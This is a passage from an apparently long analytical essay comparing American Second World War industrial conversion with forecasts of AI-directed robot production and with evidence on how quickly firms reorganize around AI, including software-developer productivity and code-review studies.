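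The war also held back other public investment. The stock of roads, bridges, waterworks and similar public capital grew by 0.15 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948, down from 4.17 per cent between 1929 and 1941. Field considers such projects an important source of productivity growth in the 1930s.

### Switching back in 1945 and 1946

In the year to June 1945, about 39 per cent of the American labour force was in the armed forces or defence work. A year later the share was about 9 per cent, and unemployment was still only 2.6 per cent. Mobilization never moved so large a share of the labour force in a single year. Some people, including many women who had taken war jobs, left paid work and so weren't counted as unemployed, but employers still absorbed millions of former soldiers and munitions workers.

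Firms had advantages in 1945 that they had lacked in 1942. They were mostly returning to products they knew how to make, and many of the first post-war cars were slightly altered 1942 models. Car designers had been allowed to resume work in the autumn of 1944, and Field dates the return of car production to October 1945. Customers had savings and had waited years for new goods. The government had removed most of its economic controls by 1947, so firms were responding mainly to ordinary demand.

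The speed of reconversion suggests that firms can reorganize quickly without wartime orders when they know what to make and expect to sell it. It also suggests that much of the difficulty in 1942 came from making unfamiliar products, because firms had to clear their factory floors both then and after the war. But restoring production did not immediately restore efficiency. Total factor productivity in manufacturing was still lower in 1948 than in 1941.

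Even the change in total output is uncertain. One official series falls by 19 per cent between 1945 and 1946, while Kuznets's estimate rises by about 8 per cent. Kuznets valued munitions differently and left out the armed forces' pay and subsistence.

### The cost of haste and the cost of war

The United States would have suffered many of these losses, which included the deaths of about 405,000 servicemen, however slowly it had mobilized. Submarines would still have sunk tankers, and civilians would still have gone without the metal and labour that went into weapons, although a slower programme could have spread those shortages over more years.

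Haste increased the cost mainly by requiring more factory capacity. American factories built just over 300,000 aircraft between 1940 and 1945. Spread evenly over ten years, that total would have required capacity for about 30,000 a year. Instead, the factories needed roughly three times as much to build 95,000 in 1944 alone, and had little use for most of it a year later. Haste also led officials to order more than industry could make, which caused much of the hoarding, and it contributed to some of the weak welds in the Liberty ships.

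Changing products would have lowered productivity even without a world war. Field cites research by Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro, who found that manufacturing productivity suffered in the first years after each American military build-up for Korea, for Vietnam and under President Reagan. Those build-ups were much smaller, and the country did not lose its supply of a vital material during any of them. The 11 per cent fall between 1941 and 1944 therefore probably overstates how much haste alone reduced efficiency, even if Field's output figures are right.

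A slower programme would have wasted less but delivered fewer weapons in 1942 and 1943. Field argues that the Allies could not have invaded France when they did without what American industry accomplished in those two years.

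## From converted car plants to robot production

A company can copy a computer program in seconds, but it has to build each robot from metal, motors and sensors. If AI could control robots as skilfully as people use their own bodies, the supply of robots would limit how much physical work it could do. Several writers on AI takeoff expect converted car plants to remove this limit within a few years, citing the Second World War as the precedent.

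### A billion robots a year

Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, that car factories could be converted to build robots. Robot makers produced hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, he said, while car firms built more than 60 million cars and took in over $2 trillion. American industry had converted to war production over several years without a superhuman intelligence to manage each step. If the car industry produced the same total mass in robots as it now does in cars, it could make about a billion human-sized robots a year.

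In January 2025 Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, worked through the sum, assuming that half the industry's capacity would carry over:

- 90 million cars × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg of cars
- 135 billion kg × 50 per cent = 67.5 billion kg of robots
- 67.5 billion kg ÷ 80 kg per robot = about 840 million robots

Todd rounded this to a billion a year and thought the industry could perhaps reach it in under five years. Shulman's figure of 60 million cars would give about 560 million. The difference hardly matters, because Todd wanted only the right order of magnitude. The 50 per cent figure matters more, because it has to account for every difference between making robots and making cars, and Todd offered no evidence for it.

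Todd asked readers who knew about manufacturing to correct him. One argued that a kilogram of robot needs more machining and assembly than a kilogram of car, and Todd agreed that he should have allowed another factor of two. A much more pessimistic commenter on Todd's article thought that mass production would take 20 years. He compared robots with medical robots and chip-making equipment, which have many finely fitted moving parts and are still built largely by hand.

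Shulman expected hands to be the scarcest part. Robot hands are expensive partly because firms make so few of them, which is because nobody has had the software to use them well. Until production caught up, he suggested, AI could direct human workers instead. An untrained worker would wear a headset and a smartphone camera, and an AI would tell him what to do next. American employers did something similar in 1941, when they kept scarce experts for the hardest operations and taught beginners the rest. An AI coach could watch every beginner at once, which no wartime instructor could do, but it could not give them manual dexterity.

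### Growth from a small base

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, responded to Todd by comparing growth rates rather than tonnage. He recalled that wartime output of combat aircraft had grown about tenfold in one to two years and then roughly doubled each year. From this he guessed that a country that saw humanoid robots as the key to victory could increase annual production from 10,000 to a billion in five years. That would require tenfold growth every year, and Todd pointed out that wartime production had not grown quite that fast.

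Wartime industry grew far less than the 100,000-fold increase needed to go from 10,000 robots to a billion. American military aircraft output grew 16-fold between 1940 and 1944, and the Maritime Commission's tonnage grew 57-fold between 1939 and 1943. If robot output grew tenfold in the first year and doubled in each of the next four, as Kokotajlo himself says aircraft output did, it would rise from 10,000 to 1.6 million.

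Todd's estimate starts from the capacity of the car industry rather than from the few robots that firms make today, so it does not depend on such growth rates. Packard, likewise, did not have to grow from a small maker of aircraft engines into a large one. But the estimate does depend on whether car plants can make robots. If they can't, Todd calculated, it would take 17 years to reach a billion even if output doubled every year. He thought early profit margins of 90 to 99 per cent would give firms a huge incentive to convert, though he accepted that incentives and coordination were probably stronger during the war.

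Kokotajlo expected that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every kind of thinking, would bring robot production to a billion a year within about a year. He imagined it studying the records of firms such as Tesla and Ford, then spending a week planning how to refit existing factories to make about a million robots a year. Carrying out the plan would take another six months. He cited SpaceX, which he estimated works about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, as evidence that good management can overcome bottlenecks.

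Three months later, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) used the wartime comparison in a detailed fictional scenario. In the story, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. The United States and China then set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories, governments waive most regulations, and human workers take instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Converted factories make robots, the robots help build better factories, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month.

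That is 12 million a year, about one eightieth of the rate Kokotajlo had suggested in January for the same stage. Several people wrote the scenario, and it includes many kinds of robots, so the lower rate doesn't prove that he had changed his mind.

*AI 2027* estimates that the zones' economy would double in about a year if they had to supply themselves, and faster if they could trade with everyone else. One of its reference points is that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. This comparison has the same weakness as Shulman's. A car factory buys most of its parts, so hundreds of other plants produce much of the weight of its cars, and those plants would have to double too.

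### Growth rates after a demand shock

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, is the most careful test of these estimates so far. Denain and Rivière suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, so that demand is almost unlimited and money is no obstacle. They assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave aside the possibility of robots helping to build more robots.

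They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They don't expect this pace to last, because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing rather than useful work. Output of four-legged robots, used mainly for inspection and security, was about 81,000 and doubling every ten months.

Denain and Rivière compared yearly growth before and after six demand shocks to see how much a sudden need can speed up production. A growth figure of 2 means output doubled each year. The last column shows growth after the shock divided by growth before it.

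| Product | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.24 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.74 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.45 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

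They take a range of 1.4 to 2.2 from what they call the most comparable cases. This range leaves out the fastest case, rubber, and the slowest, small drones that a pilot steers through an on-board camera. The drones' low ratio is surprising, because their makers started in small workshops and reached more than 2 million a year without purpose-built factories. It may be low because it covers worldwide production. The rubber figure depends heavily on the years chosen, since American output of Buna-S alone rose 49-fold between 1942 and 1943 and less than fourfold the year after.

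Denain and Rivière then multiply today's growth rates by 1.4 and 2.2. Four-legged robots double every ten months, so their output grows by a factor of 2^(12/10), or 2.30, each year. After a shock, that would become 3.22 at the low end and 5.05 at the high end. The new doubling times are

12 × ln 2 / ln 3.22 = 7.1 months

12 × ln 2 / ln 5.05 = 5.1 months

which is close to the 5 to 8 months they report. For robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones, the same sum gives roughly 8 to 20 months, a wider range than their 10 to 16.

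This method is weak because it adds a wartime acceleration to products that are already growing quickly. At those rates, the output of four-legged robots would grow 33- to 129-fold in three years. From 1940 to 1943, their best three years, the Maritime Commission's yards increased their tonnage 30-fold, and American military aircraft output grew 14-fold. The low end of the robot range is therefore about equal to the fastest wartime growth in shipbuilding, and the high end is about four times as large. Rapid growth is easier for robot making because it is still a tiny industry, but of the six cases, only American tanks were already growing this fast before the shock.

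If the shock came at the end of 2027, these rates would bring output to 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière lower that estimate after looking at factories and parts.

### Factories, floor space and reducers

A new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if money were no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Refitting an American car plant takes about six to ten months, and Ford needed eight to ten months to switch its large Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles.

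Louisville is a favourable case, since the plant went on making vehicles. Ford's conversion there was closer to a very large model change than to Packard's switch from cars to aircraft engines, which took 11 months from agreement to the first engines on test. Conversion therefore seems to take about as long now as it did in 1940. In China, converting a plant saves little or no time, because a new factory can be built just as quickly.

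An estimate based on floor space is much lower than one based on mass. Agility Robotics built a 70,000-square-foot factory called RoboFab to make 10,000 humanoids a year, but it now makes only 150 to 500. Denain and Rivière assume that it will eventually reach 60 per cent of its target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot, so a robot would need about as much floor space as a car, although it weighs a twentieth as much. Converting every car assembly plant in the world would then yield around 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. This estimate relies on one small factory's unmet target, so the true number could be quite different, but it suggests that weight is a poor guide to how much work a machine takes to build.

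Parts set a much lower limit. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a robot's joint needs the opposite. A reducer is a compact set of gears between the two that trades speed for force. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 precision reducers, of several kinds. Denain and Rivière compared the world's yearly output of each part with the number a humanoid needs:

| Part | Humanoids a year that current output could supply |
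|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, for example, and each humanoid in the calculation uses six, which limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. That is about 30 times the number built in 2025, but it assumes that robot makers get every reducer, leaving none for existing buyers such as the makers of industrial arms. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are plentiful enough not to limit production.

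A shortage of specialized parts explains most of the gap between 500,000 robots and a billion. The car industry has ample steel, floor space and assembly workers, but being able to produce the same mass as a billion robots doesn't mean it can make the 6 billion planetary reducers they would need. Output of those reducers would have to grow 2,000-fold, or 11 doublings, which would take five and a half years if it doubled every six months.

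Car firms could make some of the missing parts, because they already cut gears for transmissions. But a robot reducer is smaller than a transmission and has to be made more precisely, and nobody seems to have counted how many of the industry's gear-cutting machines could make one. Reuther met the same objection in 1942, when the question was whether car-plant lathes could do war work.

The shortage should ease, because firms can make reducers without the clean rooms that chip factories need, and Chinese manufacturers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to reach about four times its present level by 2030 even without a demand shock, and think 10 to 30 times is plausible with one. Robots with very dexterous hands would use up some of the gain. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most firms copied it, the number of reducers per robot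 could triple. But the first large markets are probably warehouses and light manufacturing, where simple grippers are enough.

Denain and Rivière conclude that, three years after a shock at the end of 2027, producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. Firms would spend much of 2028 building capacity, so only about two of the three years would add much output. The central estimate for four-legged robots, which are simpler, is 8 to 15 million. Drones could reach 100 to 200 million without hitting any hard limit.

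The table puts these figures beside the earlier ones. The robots in *AI 2027* are of several kinds, and the rest are humanoids.

| Estimate | Robots a year | When | Who directs the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | about 1 billion | perhaps within 5 years | people |
| Kokotajlo, January 2025 | 1 billion | about a year after superintelligence | superintelligence |
| *AI 2027* | 12 million | about a year after superintelligence | superintelligence |
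| Denain and Rivière | 5–10 million | 3 years after a demand shock | people |

If output reached 10 million at the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, it would pass a billion in 2037, nearly ten years after the shock. A sceptical contributor to Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects that going from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots will take 10 to 20 years. He compares robots with Waymo's driverless taxis, which already work but will take years to replace most ordinary taxis. Epoch's figures are closer to his timetable than to Todd's.

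### An economy that builds its own workers

These estimates are of little use for predicting what happens once there are enough robots to build more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group describes as a rough note, divides the process into three stages in which AI first directs human workers, robots then replace them, and much later very small machines build things faster than large ones can.

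Forethought estimates that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. AI coaching would make workers twice as productive, better planning would make firms three times as productive, and office workers who lost their jobs to AI would double the number of manual workers. The first two gains probably overlap, because the best firms presumably owe part of their lead to better workers. The wartime supervisor courses are also a reason for caution, since they were credited with raising productivity by about a quarter over ten years, not threefold. Constant AI supervision could do far more than a short course, but there is no precedent for it.

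Forethought bases its estimate for the second stage on American manufacturing, which each year produces goods worth about half as much as its buildings and machinery. If factories made only more factories, they would take two years to double. Running them around the clock would shorten that time, and having very capable AI direct the work might cut it by a further factor of two to four. After allowing for construction time, Forethought estimates that doubling would take roughly a year. By comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

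Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has since made a much more detailed calculation. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses input-output tables, in which the American government records what each of about 400 industries buys from all the others. The tables show, for instance, how much electricity and machinery go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Binder replaces every worker with robots and computers, keeps the production methods of 2017, and looks for the highest growth rate g at which, for every product,

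output ≥ materials used + worn-out equipment replaced + g × equipment in use

The last term is the new equipment needed to expand every industry at the rate g. If machines worth $100 billion could make $80 billion of new machines a year after covering materials and wear, g would be 0.8 and the economy would double in ln 2 / 0.8 years, or a little over ten months. If people consumed half that surplus, g would be 0.4 and doubling would take about 21 months.

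Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* reaches a result close to this example, a maximum rate of 0.79 a year with plants running almost continuously. The cost of robots has little effect. A $30,000 robot that replaced labour worth $30 an hour, day and night, would pay for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the economy would still double in just over two years at present levels of plant use.

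These rates apply only to an economy that already consists largely of machinery, metals, construction and energy. Today's economy mostly produces consumer goods and services, so it would first have to shift toward these industries. Binder models this shift with an imaginary planner who decides how much each of 71 industries invests, while consumption stays at its present level. He uses energy output to track the size of the whole economy, because every industry needs energy and power stations are slow to expand. The table shows how many years after full automation energy output reaches each level.

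| Plant use | Twice today's output | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Round the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The first row takes longer only because factories stand empty for much of the week. Robots would solve the problem of staffing a night shift, but not shortages like those that stopped American production lines in 1942. The table also assumes that a new factory starts producing as soon as someone pays for it. With realistic construction delays, the 2.4 years become about four.

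### Why conversion matters for robots and not for energy

Binder also tested whether the planner could speed things up through conversion on the largest possible scale, taking apart existing buildings and machinery and using them for something else. This saved a few months at most, even when he assumed an unrealistically large share of their value would survive. Most existing capital is already used to make things people need, and much of the rest is housing and shops, which are little use for making machinery. Letting people put off buying durable goods such as cars made almost no difference either.

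Car plants could still matter a great deal for robots. Shulman put the car industry at 2 or 3 per cent of the economy, with revenue of more than $2 trillion, against tens of billions of dollars for the robot industry. Converting even a tenth of the car industry could therefore multiply robot production several times, as long as the parts were available. But it would add almost nothing to the electricity supply, because a car plant cannot generate power. Similarly, in 1942 converted car plants supplied the army with trucks and guns but did nothing to relieve the shortages of copper and rubber.

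In Binder's model, the number of robots in existence passes 20 million around the fourth year with round-the-clock operation, which is broadly in line with Epoch's range. After that, energy and raw materials limit growth much more than the supply of robots does.

The model cannot show whether reducers would be a bottleneck, because it divides the economy into only 71 industries and groups reducers into a much larger category. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* raised the same problem with advanced computer chips, which take years of investment to produce in larger numbers. Binder doubted that chips would be a serious obstacle, but he agreed that his tables might obscure one. In Binder's account for general readers, machine tools are scarce at the start of the boom, as they were in 1941, and investors bid against everyone else for machinery and construction workers.

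Unlike the American armed services in 1942, Binder's planner also never orders more than industry can make. In a real robot boom, rival firms and governments would place the orders, so the model is best read as showing the fastest change that present production methods allow. The person who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, on a discussion forum similarly wrote that Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

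### What superintelligent direction could shorten

Those who expect faster change reply that ordinary managers ran the wartime conversion, many of them learning on the job. Todd guesses that superintelligence could make an expansion two to ten times as fast as any in the past. Kokotajlo goes further and treats five times the wartime pace as a lower bound.

The wartime evidence partly supports forecasts that a superintelligence could convert car plants to robot production quickly, because much of the delay came from planning and coordination. Firms waited for drawings, and Ford spent far longer getting Willow Run's tooling and workforce right than constructing the building. A superintelligence could presumably draw the tooling in hours, simulate the line before anyone built it, and coach every new worker. It would also know which plants had suitable machines, a question Reuther and Knudsen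 never settled.

Other steps depend less on knowing what to do. Someone still has to pour the concrete, cast and machine the dies, deliver the machine tools, and run the first robots long enough to find out what wears out. Even in Kokotajlo's account, planning takes a week and carrying out the plan takes six months. Suppose a conversion takes 24 months, with 16 for design, correcting mistakes and training, and 8 for physical work that intelligence cannot speed up. If superintelligence did the first part ten times as fast, the conversion would take 9.6 months, or two and a half times as fast overall. To make the whole conversion ten times as fast, it would have to speed up the physical work about as much as the planning.

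Better coordination could not improve on Binder's figures, because his planner already makes the best possible investment decisions, but he assumes the technology of 2017, which leaves room for better methods. Production without workers, for example, needs fewer inputs, so more output is left for expansion. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* points out that a mine without miners needs no canteen, offices or payroll system, and that trucks without drivers need no cabs.

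A superintelligence could probably help most with reducers by designing robots that need fewer of them. The Maritime Commission similarly avoided scarce turbines when it chose the Liberty ship's engine. A robot on wheels with simple grippers can do many factory jobs, and Binder notes that amputees have farmed and welded with hooks that had no sense of touch. But even if each robot used a fifth as many planetary reducers, a billion robots would still need 400 times as many as the world now makes. The change would save little more than two of the 11 doublings.

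## Would pressure speed the reorganization of firms around AI?

A firm can start using an AI system within a day, without new gears or machine tools. Most of the delay comes afterwards, as managers connect the system to the firm's records, decide what work to give it, retrain staff and find out where it makes mistakes. Managers of war plants did comparable work when they split up skilled jobs and planned new production lines, but the government had promised to buy their output and had often paid for the building.

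### Three kinds of pressure

Writers on AI takeoff often cite "racing" as the source of pressure, but the word covers very different situations. Companies could compete for customers, governments could compete for military advantage without fighting, or a country could mobilize its whole economy as the United States did in 1942.

| | Market rivalry | Military race without war | Full mobilization |
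|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Many customers with different needs | The armed forces, for a small part of output | The government, for much of output |
| Product | Unsettled | Settled for some weapons and software | Chosen by officials, though often revised |
| Who bears the loss if it fails | The firm and its investors | The government on its own contracts | Mostly the government |
| Slack | Whatever staff and computing power firms can spare | Much the same | Idle workers, plus those freed by bans on other work |
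| Know-how | Firms keep it from rivals | Partly secret | Officials can press firms to share it |

In 1942 an engine maker knew who would buy its engines, roughly how many they would buy, and which design to build. An insurer that wants to rebuild its claims department around AI has no such design to follow. AI systems also keep changing. Austin tooled up to build the Battle bomber, which was obsolete by the time deliveries began, and a firm that fits its routines closely to this year's AI model could make the same mistake.

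Competition doesn't always make it safer for a firm to change early. A firm that waits may lose customers, but it can also learn from the mistakes of whoever goes first. American car firms competed fiercely in 1941, which was one reason none of them wanted to convert to war production alone.

Firms adopting AI also need less slack in the labor market than wartime manufacturers did, because they can run more copies of an AI system without hiring anyone, as long as they can pay for the computing power. But the people who understand a department well enough to redesign it usually have full-time jobs in that department. Wright faced the same problem when it took experienced machinists off production to teach beginners, and unemployed workers could not have replaced them.

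The largest difference between wartime conversion and AI adoption may be know-how. Aircraft firms could copy line production from the car industry, and the Training Within Industry program spread methods that well-run firms already used. Few firms have yet worked out how to organize themselves around AI, so others have less to copy.

A military race without war would put most of its pressure on the armed forces and their suppliers. No peacetime race has drawn in nearly as large a share of the workforce as American mobilization did in World War II. Hospitals and retailers would face little pressure from such a race unless the government also paid them to change.

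### How the stages add up

Suppose reorganization consists of stages that follow one another. If stage i normally takes L_i months and pressure divides that time by a compression factor c_i, the total lag is

T = L_1/c_1 + L_2/c_2 + … + L_n/c_n

The table applies this to an imaginary insurer that is handing much of its claims work to AI. All the numbers are invented.

| Stage | Normal months | Factor under market rivalry | Months | Factor under mobilization | Months |
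|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and buying the system | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Connecting it to records and software | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Redesigning jobs and training staff | 12 | 1.5 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Trials on real claims | 7 | 1 | 7 | 1.4 | 5 |
| Total | 30 | | 20 | | 11.5 |

Rivalry makes buying the system three times as fast, but the whole change only 1.5 times as fast. Mobilization makes the whole change 2.6 times as fast. The trials are the hardest stage to shorten, because some errors are rare and some customers take months to dispute a decision. Even if the insurer could do everything else instantly, seven months of trials would limit the overall speedup to 30/7, or about 4.3 times.

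The best place to apply pressure is therefore the stage that still takes the longest. Under mobilization, halving the purchase time again would save about a week, while halving the trial time would save two and a half months.

Stages often overlap, and when they do, adding them up overstates the total time. A factor below 1 means that pressure slows a stage, as it slowed deliveries of machine tools in 1940 and 1941. Skipping a stage does not count as compressing it. If the insurer cut its trials to one month, its customers would find the remaining errors, as soldiers found the faults in the first Churchill tanks.

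### A company told to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests. These are sets of code changes that colleagues normally check before adding them to the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company was a favourable case because it sold software with AI features and did not limit its engineers' use of paid AI tools.

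The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Very little of the increase came when the order went out. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, and kept rising with use until it had roughly doubled after nine months.

These estimates compare the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. He and his colleagues prefer a more cautious estimate of a 46 per cent gain at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods gave smaller gains, one of them not statistically significant, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Developers don't appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.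 Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The order probably shortened the wait before developers started, because most of them began using the company's main AI tool in the wave that followed. But there was no similar company without a target to compare it with, so nobody can tell how soon they would have started without the order. Pressure from management seems to have done much less to shorten the months of practice that came next.

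Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish statistically from zero. The difference resembles that between building a new plant and converting an old car plant. But the newer code also used more modern programming languages, so age may not fully explain the result.

Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose by about 70 per cent. Spending on the tool per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold.

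Code review became the bottleneck. The company had three times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only one and a half times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, but the reversal rate would not reflect code that works today and will be hard to maintain in two years.

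### From written code to finished software

More code doesn't necessarily mean more software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when AI tools were less common. Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, recorded 180 per cent more sets of changes and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but published only 30 per cent more finished releases.

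Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines AI's output with human effort, such as reviewing the code or preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a very poor substitute for the human part. If both parts have equal weight, which is an assumption made here to keep the sum simple, output at one stage is

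Y = (½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where A is the work AI supplies, H is human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. Raising A to 2.8 raises output to only 1.24, and even unlimited A would raise it to only 1.26. But if human effort then doubled as well, output would reach 2.27. A firm in this position gains almost nothing from still faster code-writing and a great deal from more people to check the code, or from AI that can reliably do the checking.

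Demirer and colleagues also found little sign that customers were using more software. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any marketplace. The apps may have been poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study leaves out most software that firms write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

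One might expect AI developers to reorganize fastest, because they compete hard with one another and know the tools best. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the period studied, at least 17 per cent of their pull requests showed traces of AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without such traces. For pull requests with traces of AI, that share was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

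That gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a small number of very active people probably account for it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", presumably those who run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell below 30 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent in early 2024. The laboratories' private code could look quite different. Still, as at the software company, people wrote code faster than their colleagues could check it.

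### Adoption in the wider economy

Most businesses have moved much more slowly than software firms. The U.S. Census Bureau asks a large sample of employers every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. The share answering yes rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to the bureau's figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that rate, it would double in about 21 months. By comparison, American military aircraft output doubled every seven months in the two years before Pearl Harbor, although spreading a tool among firms differs from raising production.

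Changes to the survey question make longer comparisons unreliable. Before November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that it began asking about "Super Intelligence" in October 2026, after a presidential order renamed AI in government documents. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms that didn't know whether they used it then rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent. The share answering yes hardly changed, and had reached 25 per cent by the start of November.

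Large firms are well ahead in using AI. By October, about 41 per cent of those with at least 250 employees used it, according to Willison. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that use in the spring ranged from around 14 per cent in retail to nearly 40 per cent in the information sector. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9 per cent of firms expected at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June about that many were. If firms had suddenly rushed to adopt AI, use would probably have risen well above what they expected.

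Using AI somewhere in a business is a much smaller change than reorganizing the business around it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 57 per cent of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, and only 2 per cent of firms had cut jobs because of it. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs found that 86 per cent of small businesses that had been through its training programme used AI, but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

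The consultancy McKinsey found a similar gap in a survey of 1,719 people in May and June. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 per cent of respondents at companies with revenues above $1 billion were deploying AI agents widely in at least one function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Eighty per cent of all respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. But the share who said it had added anything to their organization's operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

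About 6 per cent of respondents reported large gains. Nearly three quarters of them said their organizations had fundamentally redesigned how work was done, compared with a quarter of the rest. Tinkoff and colleagues conclude that organizations are increasingly limited by their ability to absorb change. McKinsey sells advice on this kind of change, and the high-gain group contained only 92 people, who judged their own success. Redesign may also be easier at firms that were already doing well.

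Managers have expected AI's effects too soon. In 2025, 32 per cent of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 per cent reported that it had. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that about nine in ten had seen no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three. The productivity J-curve predicts flat results while firms are still investing in reorganization, but results would also be flat if that investment were never going to raise productivity.

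### Remote work and military software

Firms changed far faster when the COVID-19 pandemic forced them to send people home in 2020. By the usual survey estimates, Americans did 5 to 7 per cent of their paid working days at home before the pandemic and about 60 per cent in May 2020. Executives told McKinsey later that year that introducing remote work had taken about 11 days, and that they would have expected it to take more than a year. The change was roughly 40 times faster than expected, a far greater speedup than any in the wartime record.

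The expected year was only a guess, and most of it would probably have been spent arguing about whether to let people work from home. Office workers already had laptops, broadband and video calls, and they went on doing the same jobs for the same managers. Firms had little left to do except decide, and health orders made the decision for them almost overnight by removing the alternative. The 1942 ban on civilian cars also removed the alternative, but car firms then had to spend months on tooling. Firms also moved together in 2020, so none had to worry that its customers or colleagues would refuse to deal with it by video. After the emergency, the share of days worked at home settled at somewhat more than a quarter.

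Under pressure, firms could adopt AI at a speed similar to that of wartime conversion where the tools work and managers are only hesitating. Pressure would help less in a claims department whose work nobody has yet redesigned around AI.

Military programmes have had mixed results. The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in April 2017 to have AI pick out objects in drone video, and analysts were using its first software by that December. The task was narrow, and the analysts' organization stayed much as it was. In August 2023 the department announced Replicator, a more ambitious programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and similar machines within two years. Press reports at the deadline put deliveries in the hundreds. Urgency and a single buyer were not enough to meet the target, though Replicator is better evidence about production than about reorganizing offices, because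 it needed factories and new military units as well as software.

### Rivalry and testing

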